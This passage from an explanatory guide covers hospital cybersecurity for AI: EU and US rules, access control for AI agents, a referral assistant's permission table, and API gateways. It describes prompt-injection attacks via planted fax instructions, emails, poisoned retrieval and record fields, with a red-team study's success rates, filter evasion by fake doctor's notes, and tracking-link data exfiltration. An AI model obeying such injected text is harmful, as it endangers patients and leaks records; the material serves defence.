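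Article 15 also covers accidental errors and faults. *Robustness* here means that a model keeps working properly when conditions change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change unexpectedly because of an attack or because real inputs differ from the data used to test it. A poor scan that turns one drug name into another is a robustness problem, while an instruction planted in the fax is a security problem.

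Articles 12 and 19 deal with logging, and Article 26 deals with the duties of deployers. They are part of the high-risk rules, so they start on the same dates. Guides written before July 2026 may give old dates or wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each addition and deletion in the text, so a hospital's lawyers can easily check the changes there.

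Nobody has yet settled what an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity means in practice. Under the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to harmonised European standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. One standard for high-risk systems, covering quality management at organisations that provide AI, came out that month, and the rest were still in development. Until a cybersecurity standard exists, a hospital can ask its supplier for attack success rates on the version it will run.

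### A dispute over AI in medical devices

AI medical devices in the EU must also meet the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) or, for laboratory tests, a parallel regulation (the IVDR). Makers dislike satisfying two sets of rules for one product. The Omnibus didn't remove medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk class, but a recital published by the Council of the EU describes how the Commission can reduce the overlap by limiting particular AI Act requirements for products whose own rules already give equivalent protection.

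A proposal from December 2025 would go further by moving both device regulations to Section B of the AI Act's annex. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to medical devices only if the Commission specifically added them. The purpose is to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers, according to the European Parliament (2025).

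Parliament's public health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026 and largely kept it, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. It isn't law yet, because Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing and inspection companies, warned on the day of the vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such checks and would lose work if the requirements were relaxed.

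The disagreement is largely about whether the device rules protect against attacks on AI as well as Article 15 would. If they do, a second assessment adds cost but little safety. Otherwise, the maker of an X-ray model could lose a clear legal reason to test for poisoning and evasion. In the meantime, a hospital can require those tests in its purchase contract. Taylor Wessing expected lawmakers to settle how the two sets of rules fit together mainly through the device reform, so the 2028 date for medical devices may change again.

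### NIS2 and the United Kingdom

NIS2 is the EU's directive on the security of network and information systems. *Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of cybersecurity in healthcare, includes it among the laws that matter for medical AI and describes the health system as critical infrastructure. NIS2 concerns an organisation's systems as a whole, so a fax server matters whether or not it feeds an AI model. As a directive, NIS2 takes effect through national laws, so a hospital needs to check its own country's version.

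A UK hospital works under NHS requirements and the UK's own medical device rules. It can't assume that a supplier's EU paperwork satisfies either, so it should ask for separate evidence of UK compliance.

### Voluntary frameworks

Four publications from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can help with a threat model. The AI Risk Management Framework offers a general approach to managing AI risk, and the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives teams a shared vocabulary. The Cyber AI Profile and control overlays deal more directly with cybersecurity. A hospital doesn't need to work through all four. The taxonomy is useful for identifying threats, and the overlays for choosing controls. The HSCC guide also maps its advice to laws and standards, which saves some of the work.

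ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate may show that a supplier has a sensible process, but it is little evidence that a particular model can resist a fax written to manipulate it. It also doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, because only harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal carry the legal presumption of conformity.

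ASPR's cybersecurity goals for the health sector are also voluntary, and prioritize multi-factor authentication, asset inventories, timely patching and incident planning. The first two also appear in the proposed HIPAA changes, so a hospital that follows the goals will have less to do if the proposal becomes law.

The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, has issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group. Hospitals may feel pressure to follow an accreditor's advice, but they should record it as guidance, not a legal duty.

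In August 2026 the Coalition also formed a cybersecurity work group in response to Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which the group says shorten attacks and make it easier to steal PHI on a large scale. The group also expects such models to help defenders find weaknesses and respond to incidents. PYMNTS's *Coalition for Health AI Mounts Effort Against Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the group planned to publish a series of playbooks at the end of the year.

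The playbooks will therefore probably cover attackers who use AI in more depth than attacks on a hospital's own AI. They could give the invented hospital a reason to raise its likelihood score for a stolen key, but are less likely to change the score for a forged letter, which was already easy to write.

A voluntary framework can become binding through a contract. If a hospital's contract requires its supplier to follow a particular NIST document, the supplier has to comply even though no regulator would require it. The contract should name the edition and say whether it is a draft, so that both sides know what they agreed to.

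### Using the threat model as evidence

The table matches the main legal duties to the parts of the threat model that can help show compliance.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Evidence from the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA risk analysis | Binding on the hospital | Threats, scores, reasons and residual risk |
| HIPAA access control | Binding on the hospital | Trust boundaries and the access each account or key needs |
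| HIPAA audit controls | Binding on the hospital | Threat of an untraceable false entry, with its matching logs |
| HIPAA technology inventory and network map | Proposed | Asset list and data-flow diagram |
| HIPAA yearly confirmation from business associates | Proposed | List of controls that depend on the supplier |
| FDA cybersecurity requirements | Binding on device makers | Supplier's threat model of the product |
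| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Supplier's tests for poisoning, evasion and data leaks |
| AI Act, logging and deployers' duties | Same dates as Article 15 | Intended use, clinician's review and planned logs |
| NIS2 | Binding through national law | Routes into the hospital's network and dependence on suppliers |

A threat model is good evidence only if the hospital has implemented the controls it lists. If it lists a log that nobody switched on, it could make matters worse in an investigation, because it proves that the hospital knew about the risk. Each entry should therefore link to a test result or a setting that someone has checked.

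### Where the law requires less

The forged letter shows the gap most clearly. Multi-factor authentication doesn't stop it, because the sender never logs in. Encryption doesn't either, and a scan for known weaknesses would find nothing wrong with a fax line that is working normally. Article 15's examples come closer, but they describe attacks on an AI system, and here the model may work perfectly and accurately summarise a false document. None of these measures would have led the invented hospital to call the referring practice about dangerous drugs, which it does because its threat model showed the need.

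Hospitals have to identify the threat of forged letters themselves, although a regulator could reasonably say that the duty to analyse risk is broad and that a careful analysis would include it. Two hospitals could both produce a risk analysis, and only one might consider that a stranger could fax in a forged letter.

Yearly penetration tests have a similar weakness. A test might cover every server without including a hostile fax, so the hospital has to ask for hostile faxes to be included. The supplier may also replace a rented model several times between tests. The HIPAA proposal calls for ongoing review of the risk analysis and a yearly update, but the threat model sets a clearer trigger by requiring new tests whenever the AI model, its tools or its data change.

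More detailed laws wouldn't necessarily solve these problems. Rules about particular attacks could soon be out of date, and small hospitals already struggle with their existing paperwork. The greater danger for a small hospital is spending its whole security budget on documents. It must meet binding duties, but it can use the threat model to rank everything else. For a hospital that receives many faxed referrals, an hour spent calling practices about dangerous drugs may protect patients more than an hour spent on a voluntary certificate.

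## Access control for staff, software and AI agents

HIPAA requires hospitals to control access to PHI, but each hospital largely decides who may see what. In the invented hospital, a nurse, the connecting program and the referral assistant can all request the same blood test result. Access control first verifies who or what is making the request (authentication), then determines whether to allow it (authorisation).

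### How a request is authorised

A nurse in the heart clinic might ask the referral assistant to add a patient's latest kidney results to a summary. Before releasing the results, the EHR should check who is asking, through which software, for which patient and for what purpose, since any of these can affect whether access should be allowed. The nurse may read the results of a patient referred to the clinic but not those of a neighbour, and may use the referral assistant but not a public chatbot.

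Role-based access control, the simplest approach, gives everyone in the same job the same rights. It is easy to manage because the hospital sets the rights of heart clinic nurses once instead of nurse by nurse. But these rights don't depend on the patient, so a role on its own might let every nurse open every record. Attribute-based access control also checks facts about the request, such as whether the patient has an open referral to the nurse's clinic.

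Attribute-based rules can cover all four points, but they depend on accurate data. A nurse covering a shift on another ward may be unable to open records there if nobody has updated the rota. Purpose is especially hard to check because software can't detect why someone wants a record. An open referral is a reasonable proxy, but it would also let in a curious colleague from the same clinic. The invented hospital uses roles to set the maximum access a person can have, and attributes to narrow it for each request.

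### Shared workstations and emergencies

These rules only work if the person at the keyboard is the account holder. Multi-factor authentication makes it harder to log in as someone else, but it can't show who uses the computer afterwards. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven says in an interview by Zorz (2026), *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that banks put obstacles in front of their customers to protect them from fraud, while hospitals relax some controls because any delay may affect a patient. Ward workstations, for example, stay logged in for an entire shift.

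Two-factor login verifies a nurse's identity only at the moment of login. If the session stays open, anyone who later uses the workstation has the nurse's permissions and access to the nurse's patients' records, and their actions appear in the logs under the nurse's name. An AI assistant can make this worse, because one typed question may gather information that would otherwise take many screens to find.

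Preuveneers warns that people work around controls that get in their way. The invented hospital therefore asks for the second factor only at the start of a shift, instead of logging staff out every few minutes. Workstations lock after a few minutes without use, and staff reopen their own session by tapping a badge. They tap again to sign a summary, so that the signature belongs to the person who read it, although a borrowed badge would defeat this.

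Access rules need an exception for emergencies. "Break-glass" access lets a clinician open a record outside their normal rights, and someone reviews the reason later. Preuveneers sums up the principle as "allow first, audit afterwards". Refusing a legitimate request could lead to a patient's death, whereas a privacy officer can investigate improper access the next day. The officer may accuse the wrong person, however, if the request came from a workstation that a colleague had left logged in.

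The referral assistant should have no break-glass access. The sender of a fax can falsely claim that a case is an emergency, and a clinician who needs the record urgently can open it in the EHR. When a clinician uses break-glass access, it should apply only to that clinician's EHR session, not to the assistant.

### Short-lived keys for software

Software can't authenticate with a staff badge, so it needs a non-human identity. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that hospitals keep an inventory of these identities, replace their credentials on a schedule and revoke them when they retire a system. An AI system must not run under a shared human account. The hospital should be able to trace each action to both the AI system and the person who authorised it to operate, which also depends on audit logging.

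The Council also recommends "just-in-time" credentials where feasible, which are keys that a system issues for a task and that expire soon afterwards. When a fax arrives at the invented hospital, a small program outside the model issues a key that can read one patient's medication list and recent results for ten minutes. The API gateway checks the key on every call. A thief who copies this key gets a few details about one patient, whereas a permanent key might open every record. This is largely why the threat model lowers the impact score of a stolen key from 5 to 3. The program that issues the keys needs the strongest protection, because an intruder who controls it can create more keys.

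The model must not choose which patient the key covers. Otherwise, instructions in a fax could make the assistant open any record in the hospital. A separate program matches the fax to a patient by name, date of birth and address, and a clerk settles doubtful cases. A forger who knows those details can still make the assistant open that patient's record, but the results go into a draft for hospital staff, so the forger never sees them.

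Hospitals need to check an AI agent's permissions during a task as well as when it begins. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that changing or withdrawing permission must interrupt an agent that is already working. It also describes "orphaned" agents, which keep running after someone has shut down the agent that started them. If a supplier reports a compromise, the invented hospital cancels the assistant's keys, and the assistant's next call fails even in the middle of a task.

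The US has no finished standard for software and AI agent identity and authorization that hospitals can ask suppliers to follow yet. Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a draft concept paper for NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February 2026. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still lists the project as soliciting comments. In the meantime, a hospital can ask a supplier how long its keys last, what each key gives access to and how quickly the hospital can cancel it.

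### The confused deputy

A program can be tricked into using its valid permissions for someone who lacks them. Security researchers call this the confused-deputy problem, and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives the classic example. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission asked it to save some output under the name of the billing file in the same directory. The compiler did so and overwrote the bills. In the formal definition, the user lacks a right that the deputy (here, the compiler) has, and the user's request causes the deputy to exercise that right.

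AI agents easily fit this definition. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries, and the agent looks them up with its own administrative rights. At the invented hospital, a receptionist might ask the referral assistant what a patient's psychiatric notes contain. If the assistant uses a broad service account, the EHR would check the assistant's permissions instead of the receptionist's and release the notes.

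The remedy is to make the assistant act with the user's rights. The EHR then releases only what both the receptionist and the assistant may see, which excludes the notes.

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions doesn't help when the request comes from a document, because the user may already have the permissions the attacker wants. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such an attack. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on the task's read-only limit. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which agent is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

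A cardiologist is allowed to order heart scans, so an AI assistant with all of the cardiologist's rights could order one in response to an instruction in a fax. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require every step of an agent's authority to be cryptographically traceable to a human grant. This helps only if the grant is limited to a particular task. If the cardiologist asks for a summary, the assistant needs permission only to read and draft.

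Least privilege means limiting permissions to what a task needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically get the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task requires it. Restricting an agent to a short list of tools is not enough, because a permitted tool can do harm with the wrong inputs. For example, an agent handling a referral can safely use a tool to read the referred patient's blood results, but would breach privacy by using it to read anyone else's.

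In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three agent-building toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three could limit which tools an agent had, but by default none checked the specific values in each call against a fixed policy before carrying out the call. A developer has to add that check, so a hospital should ask its supplier whether anyone did.

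Mellafe Zuvic built such a check for payments. In a test with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default setup let an agent redirect payouts to an attacker's account, while the new check blocked the identical call because the account wasn't on an approved list. The check also stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised calls by an AI attacker that could see why earlier ones had failed. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These tests were small, were run by the person who designed the control, and covered payments rather than medical uses. The principle still carries over well to medicine. People must set the approved list and keep it out of the model's reach, because otherwise the text that corrupts a call could corrupt the list too.

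For the same reason, an agent must not change its own permissions. The Health Sector Coordinating Council bars AI systems from creating credentials, widening their access or altering their own instructions without human authorisation. If a rule covered only an agent's changes to its own permissions, the agent could get around it by asking a more powerful agent for help or starting a new one with wider rights. *DelegateGuard* (2026) therefore separates permission to pass on authority from permission to use it.

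### A permission table for the referral assistant

Someone has to write these limits down, which is difficult for a general-purpose agent that might do anything on a computer. The referral assistant has one job, so its permissions fit in a table. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide lists actions that need human approval, including changes to the patient record, clinical orders and messages to patients. For high-risk systems, people can approve whole categories of these actions if the system logs each action. Critical systems need approval for every action. The invented hospital's rules are stricter than the guide requires for high-risk systems, and they forbid several actions outright.

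| Action | Can the assistant do it? | Limit or approval |
|---|---|---|
| Read the incoming fax | Yes | Only the fax it is processing |
| Read medications and recent results | Yes | Only for the matched patient, for ten minutes |
| Read other parts of that patient's record | No | A clinician opens them in the EHR |
| Read another patient's record | No | The EHR refuses the key |
| Draft a summary | Yes | A clinician signs it before it enters the EHR |
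| Flag a referral as urgent | Yes | A clinician decides when to see the patient |
| Propose an order | Yes, from a fixed list | A clinician places the order personally |
| Place, change or cancel an order | No | It has no tool or key for this |
| Change a medication or allergy list | No | A clinician makes the change in the EHR |
| Contact a patient or referring practice | No | Staff call or write |
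| Use break-glass access | No | Only clinicians have it |
| Start or call another agent | No | Only an approved redesign can add this |
| Change its instructions, tools or permissions | No | Staff use the hospital's change process |

The software around the model has to enforce every access restriction. It is worth including "never read another patient's record" in the model's instructions, but malicious instructions in a fax might cause the model to ignore that rule. The isolated execution environment's limits on network connections give further protection if a permission is set incorrectly.

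### Rebuilding a medical report generator

Kearns applied such limits when rebuilding an application that writes hospital reports, some of them about Covid-19. The original version gave a single agent all the tools and data it might need. The new version divided the work among four agents: one chose the steps without seeing patient data, one fetched the patient's record, one compared X-rays and one wrote the report. A policy file listed the tools each agent could call and blocked the rest. The new version also assembled inputs on the server, filtered for suspicious text and checked the agents' outputs.

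Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes: the user's device, retrieval poisoning (false text attached to the reference X-rays) and data-field injection (text in the free-text fields of a patient's record). Kearns ran them on five small commercial models. The original design faced all 60 attacks on each model. The redesign closed the route through the device, so it faced only the other 40, for a total of 500 trials across both designs.

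The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The first two rows divide the attacks by route, and the other rows divide the same attacks by goal.

| Attack | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval poisoning | 31% | 10% |
| Data-field injection | 42% | 25% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 40.0% | 0% |
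| All goals outside the report task, including disclosure and tool abuse | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Change the diagnosis through retrieved text | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through the patient's record | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The number of attacks that exposed patient records fell from seven to none in the new version. Report accuracy without an attack also rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, but an ordinary report took roughly 7 to 22 seconds longer. Tighter permissions therefore don't have to make an AI system less useful, although dividing the work into simpler tasks may explain much of the improvement.

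Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis or its stated probability, even though only 40% of all the attacks had that aim. The other three revealed technical details such as the agents' instructions. Access control can't block an attack that changes the diagnosis, because the attack needs only text that the report-writing agent has to read anyway, not a forbidden tool or an extra record. Two attacks were disguised as a doctor's note giving a specific probability of Covid-19, and they succeeded against all five models in both versions. The text filter rejected an order to ignore all previous instructions but let those notes through.

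The logs support crediting the policy file with only part of the improvement. Of the 43 attacks that worked on the original design but failed on the redesign, the policy file stopped six by blocking the model's call to a forbidden tool. This is good evidence that tool limits work even after an attacker has fooled the model. The text filter accounts for at most another six. The other 31 got past both controls or never went through the filter. Dividing up the data, assembling inputs on the server or checking outputs may have stopped them, and chance may have played a part. A hospital that copied only the policy file shouldn't expect the full benefit.

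Kearns also scored the results alone, knowing which version had produced them, and sorted the attacks by goal after seeing the outcomes. This makes the exact percentages less reliable, but the contrast between attacks meant to misuse tools and attacks meant to change the diagnosis is large and has a clear explanation.

Kearns proposed, but didn't test, having ordinary software copy important values into a report after the model has finished, so that injected text can't change them. The invented hospital copies the medication list from the EHR this way and shows it unchanged beside the model's summary. Drugs mentioned only in the fax have no trusted source, so a clinician still has to judge them.

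### How well human approval works

Several rows of the permission table rely on a clinician noticing a mistake. Human approval can therefore fail, as a text filter can, and the evidence suggests that it can fail often.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use of an AI adviser at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinicians could press a button to get advice from GPT-4o on the patient they were seeing, and were free to ignore it. A panel of doctors later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found actively harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians appeared to adopt 67 of the 115 (58%) in the final record, 25 fully and 42 partly. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

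Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, which they acted on 22% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Helpful advice counted as acted on only when it reduced a risk in the clinician's notes, which usually meant changing them. Harmful advice could apparently count even when the clinician changed nothing, because some of it endorsed a mistake already in the notes. The reviewers also couldn't know what a clinician had intended to do before asking the AI.

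The study shows that harmful AI advice can get past a clinician and enter the record during normal work. No attacker took part, so the 58% isn't a success rate for attacks. A deliberate attack could succeed more often, because the attacker can choose an error that looks reasonable. It could also succeed less often at the invented hospital, where the clinician has the fax next to the draft and may spot anything the model added or left out, though comparing the two wouldn't reveal a forged letter.

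Experiments that plant errors in AI advice more closely resemble an attack. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six invented cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. About 70% consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The lower score averages all six cases, so the effect on the three flawed ones was probably larger.

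Reviewing a draft may be harder still, since accepting it is the easiest option. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages, and some of the drafts contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. On average they missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

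Asking a senior colleague to sign would only partly help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. A real AI system that is usually right would build the same trust.

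Warnings may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 72 doctors, again with errors planted in the AI's advice for three of six cases. Half the doctors saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The study did not plant errors in the cases themselves. If a false statement came from the fax, the three other models would read it too and might all rate the resulting advice as correct, so the doctor would see a green light.

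Review time is also a problem. If each referral at the invented hospital takes five requests, clinicians have 2,000 drafts a day to sign, and reading each for two minutes would take them 67 hours a day. The review screen therefore puts drugs, allergies and proposed orders first, and highlights any difference between the fax, the draft and the EHR.

The hospital then tests how well clinicians' review catches errors. It adds referrals for invented patients to their queue, some with a drug missing or added in the draft. It tells clinicians to expect these tests and blocks the drafts from entering the EHR. If clinicians catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%. The team then updates the threat model with the result. For example, if the team had assumed that clinicians would catch 80% of errors but the test shows that they catch only a third, more than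 three times as many errors would get through as assumed. That would raise the likelihood rating by one point and the score for instructions in a fax from 8 to 12, above the hospital's limit for going live.

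## API gateways

Software must enforce each line of the referral assistant's permission table by refusing calls the table does not allow. The hypothetical hospital does much of this at its API gateway. For every referral, the connecting program sends the fax to the model through the gateway, and the assistant uses the gateway to request the patient's medications and recent results from the EHR.

NIST's *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (2025) recommend checking who is calling, then what they may do, and only then whether the request is well formed. Reversing the order can leak information. If a system checks the contents first and rejects a new record because the patient's name is already in use, a stranger learns that this person is a patient. General protection against floods of traffic can still come before the identity check, because it doesn't depend on the hospital's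 records.

### Identity and scope

A call to the gateway should carry two identities, the software's and the user's. If a nurse asks the assistant for a summary, the gateway checks the assistant's key, the nurse's login and ideally the workstation. When a fax arrives, the connecting program's service account takes the user's place. NIST prefers this to exempting such programs from the user check, because every exemption gives programmers another chance to make a mistake.

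For calls to the EHR, the gateway relies on SMART on FHIR, a standard for giving an app limited access to health records, published by HL7, the organisation behind FHIR. In HL7's *SMART App Launch*, the preferred way for a program to prove its identity is to sign its request with a private key, which avoids sending a shared secret that an eavesdropper could steal. The program then receives a temporary access token, whose "scopes" list what it allows.

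| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Read and search one patient's measurements, including blood results |
| `patient/Observation.c` | Add measurements of any kind for one patient, but not read them |
| `user/Observation.rs` | Read and search measurements for every patient the logged-in user may see |
| `system/Observation.rs` | Read and search measurements for every patient the EHR lets that program see |
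| `patient/*.rs` | Read and search everything about one patient, including types of data the EHR adds later |

A scope can allow more access than an app needs. For example, an app that only records blood pressure also gets permission to add every other kind of measurement. The assistant needs blood results, so the hospital adds a condition that limits its scope to laboratory measurements.

The assistant's key has patient-level scopes for the patient in the referral. Some EHRs may offer only system-level scopes to software that runs without a user. In that case, the gateway has to compare the patient in each call with the patient in the referral, because the key alone could give access to many other records.

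The EHR's own permissions still apply alongside the scopes. HL7 explains that if these permissions are narrower than the scopes, the EHR may refuse the call or report success but leave out some results. A silent omission is more dangerous than a refusal because the assistant could leave the patient's blood thinner out of a summary and nobody would see an error. The hospital can test for this with an invented patient whose full medication list it knows.

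Scopes also protect data only if the software enforces them correctly. In early 2026 the security company AISLE found 38 flaws in OpenEMR, an open-source EHR that more than 100,000 medical providers use. Twenty-four of these were missing or incorrect permission checks. One part of OpenEMR's FHIR interface returned the care teams of every patient, even to a token limited to one patient. The software applied its patient filter only to components with a particular marker, and the care-team component didn't have it. AISLE's *CVE-2026-25164* describes a broader flaw, which let anyone with a valid token read or change every patient's documents and insurance data.

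OpenEMR fixed both flaws in version 8.0.0, according to AISLE and OSV's *CVE-2026-24487* (2026). AISLE, which sells the tool that found them, describes possible attacks rather than actual break-ins. But OpenEMR already had US federal certification covering privacy and security, so certified software still needs its scopes tested.

A gateway that checked only incoming calls would have allowed these calls because their tokens were valid. One that also checked responses could have caught the care-team flaw by rejecting any response that mentioned a patient other than the one in the token.

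### Format and size

Next, the gateway checks that the request has the expected fields, format and length. It also limits size, partly because even a small file can require a lot of processing. NIST gives the example of compressed files that expand enormously when opened. The invented hospital accepts faxes of up to 40 pages and sends longer ones to a clerk rather than rejecting them, because a patient with a complicated history may well have a 60-page referral.

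These checks don't stop instructions hidden in a fax, because the instructions are ordinary text of ordinary length. Anomaly detection is the control for identifying text that looks suspicious.

### The token bucket

A rate limit caps how many requests a caller can make in a given time. One common method is the token bucket, whose tokens are counters unrelated to access tokens. Each caller has a bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a minute until it is full. Each request uses one token, and if the bucket is empty, the gateway refuses or delays the request. The capacity *b* limits sudden bursts and the refill rate *r* limits the long-run average, so a caller can make at most *b* + *rt* requests in *t* minutes.

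The referral assistant handles 10,000 requests a day, or about seven a minute, but many arrive together when doctors' offices open. A bucket of 200 tokens that refills at 20 a minute allows a burst of 200 requests but no more than 1,400 in any hour.

NIST recommends setting rate limits over short periods, such as one or five minutes. Under a daily limit, a caller who uses up the allowance by noon gets nothing until midnight. NIST also recommends a separate limit for each user, because one busy caller could otherwise use up everyone's share.

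Faxes complicate rate limiting because they all reach the gateway through the connecting program's account. A limit on that account would treat a family doctor and a junk sender as the same caller. The fax server therefore passes on the sender's number, and the gateway applies a separate rate limit to each number. Senders can fake their numbers, so this makes a flood of faxes harder but not impossible.

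### Limits across accounts

Rate limits also slow model extraction. If copying the chest X-ray model takes 50,000 queries and each account may send 600 a day (both figures are invented), an attacker needs about 83 days with one stolen account and about 8 days with ten.

A smaller bucket would barely help. At a limit of 600 requests a day, the bucket refills at 25 tokens an hour, so starting with a full bucket of 100 tokens saves the attacker only four hours. Lowering the refill rate would slow each account, but ten accounts would still be ten times as fast as one, so limits must also apply across accounts. A cap of 600 requests a day for all accounts together would remove the advantage of using several stolen accounts.

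NIST says that limits on total load do little good because one caller can crowd out the rest. Here, an attacker could use up all 600 queries and stop real X-rays from reaching the model. The hospital avoids this by reserving 400 of the 600 for the picture archive and making all other accounts share the remaining 200. An attacker with ten of those accounts would then need at least 250 days. If only the picture archive needs to send images, it would be better still for the hospital to block all other accounts from sending them.

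None of this stops an attacker who has accounts at several hospitals. Only the supplier can see the traffic from all of them, so the hospital should ask how the supplier limits queries across its customers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends requiring suppliers to document their defences against extraction.

### Reserved capacity for urgent cases

A service can be overloaded even when every caller stays within its limit. Suppose the X-ray supplier's service has been down, and the picture archive now resends 120 stored images. If the model processes four a minute, a new X-ray from the emergency department waits half an hour behind them, which could delay the diagnosis of a collapsed lung.

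Goh and colleagues recommend giving essential health services priority when demand is high. If the gateway reserves one of the four places each minute for the emergency department, the new X-ray gets through in about a minute. The backlog then takes 40 minutes to clear instead of 30, which seems an acceptable delay.

The gateway should classify a request as urgent based on its source, not its contents. If writing "urgent" on a fax gave it access to the capacity reserved for urgent requests, people who send junk faxes would soon learn to write it.

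### Patient data bound for outside services

Before a request leaves the hospital, the gateway checks where it is going and what it contains. The Health Sector Coordinating Council says hospitals must inspect prompts to outside AI services, block or redact recognisable PHI and send data only to approved destinations. The gateway therefore blocks requests to public chatbots, at least those sent from the hospital's network.

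The referral assistant's supplier has a business associate agreement, so it may receive PHI. But the model can summarise a patient's chest pain without their name, address or insurance number, so the gateway replaces these details with placeholders and restores them in the draft.

Record numbers and Social Security numbers are fairly easy to find because they have a fixed format. Names are harder because a filter that removes "Parkinson" as a surname might also remove a diagnosis. Some patients can be identified without a name, such as the only person in a small town with a rare disease. Redacting the text of a fax is useless if the connecting program also sends an image of the page, so the invented hospital sends only the text. The filter reduces how much PHI leaves the hospital, but it can't make an unapproved service safe to use.

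### Choosing the model and checking its answer

The gateway then forwards the request to the model version that the hospital has approved. It should use the version's exact name, because a supplier may also offer a general name that always points to the newest version. Some gateways can switch to another model if the first one fails. This keeps the service running but could give clinicians summaries from a model the hospital has not tested, so the invented hospital allows switching only between approved versions.

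The gateway also limits how long it waits for a response. NIST suggests about six seconds for an operation that should take five. If the X-ray model doesn't return a result in time, the image joins the worklist without an urgency label.

The gateway also checks the format of each answer. The referral assistant may return only a summary, an urgency flag and proposed orders from a fixed list. The gateway rejects anything else and removes web links. Kearns lists links to tracking images as one way an attacker could extract data. If a manipulated model puts such a link in a draft, the link's address could carry patient details to an attacker as soon as a clinician opens the draft.

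A summary that omits a blood thinner has the right format, so it passes the API gateway's checks. The clinician, the missing-drug check and the copied medication list still have to catch the omission.

A small hospital can sensibly start with identity checks, encryption, size limits and rate limits, and add the other checks later. NIST notes that reading the full contents of messages takes time and computing power, and that basic measures may bring the most benefit where resources are short.

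### Gateways for language models and tools

Some gateways are built for language models. They let applications use several suppliers' models in the same way, and they store the suppliers' keys so that each application doesn't need a copy. They can limit the amount of text as well as the number of requests. This matters because a 40-page fax and a one-page fax may each count as one request but differ greatly in cost. NIST says that organisations commonly overuse expensive AI services by accident, and it recommends hard limits on the use of outside APIs. A hard limit can stop a clinical service, so the hospital sets an alert well below it.

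An agent's calls to its tools need similar checks. Goh and colleagues recommend a separate authorisation step that blocks any call outside the agent's permitted scope before the call reaches another system.

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. A server lists tools with their names, descriptions and expected inputs, and the agent chooses one to call. Since a major revision in July 2026, gateways can route a request by a label in its header instead of having to inspect the message itself (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The label shows the type of request, such as a request for the tool list, but not whether the inputs are acceptable. The hospital's gateway therefore still has to read the inputs to check which patient a call concerns.

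### When an approved tool changes

A list of allowed tools usually identifies them by name. In Kearns's redesigned report generator, such a list would have blocked any new tool that a compromised server added. But Kearns points out that it wouldn't have detected a change to the description or behaviour of a tool already on the list.

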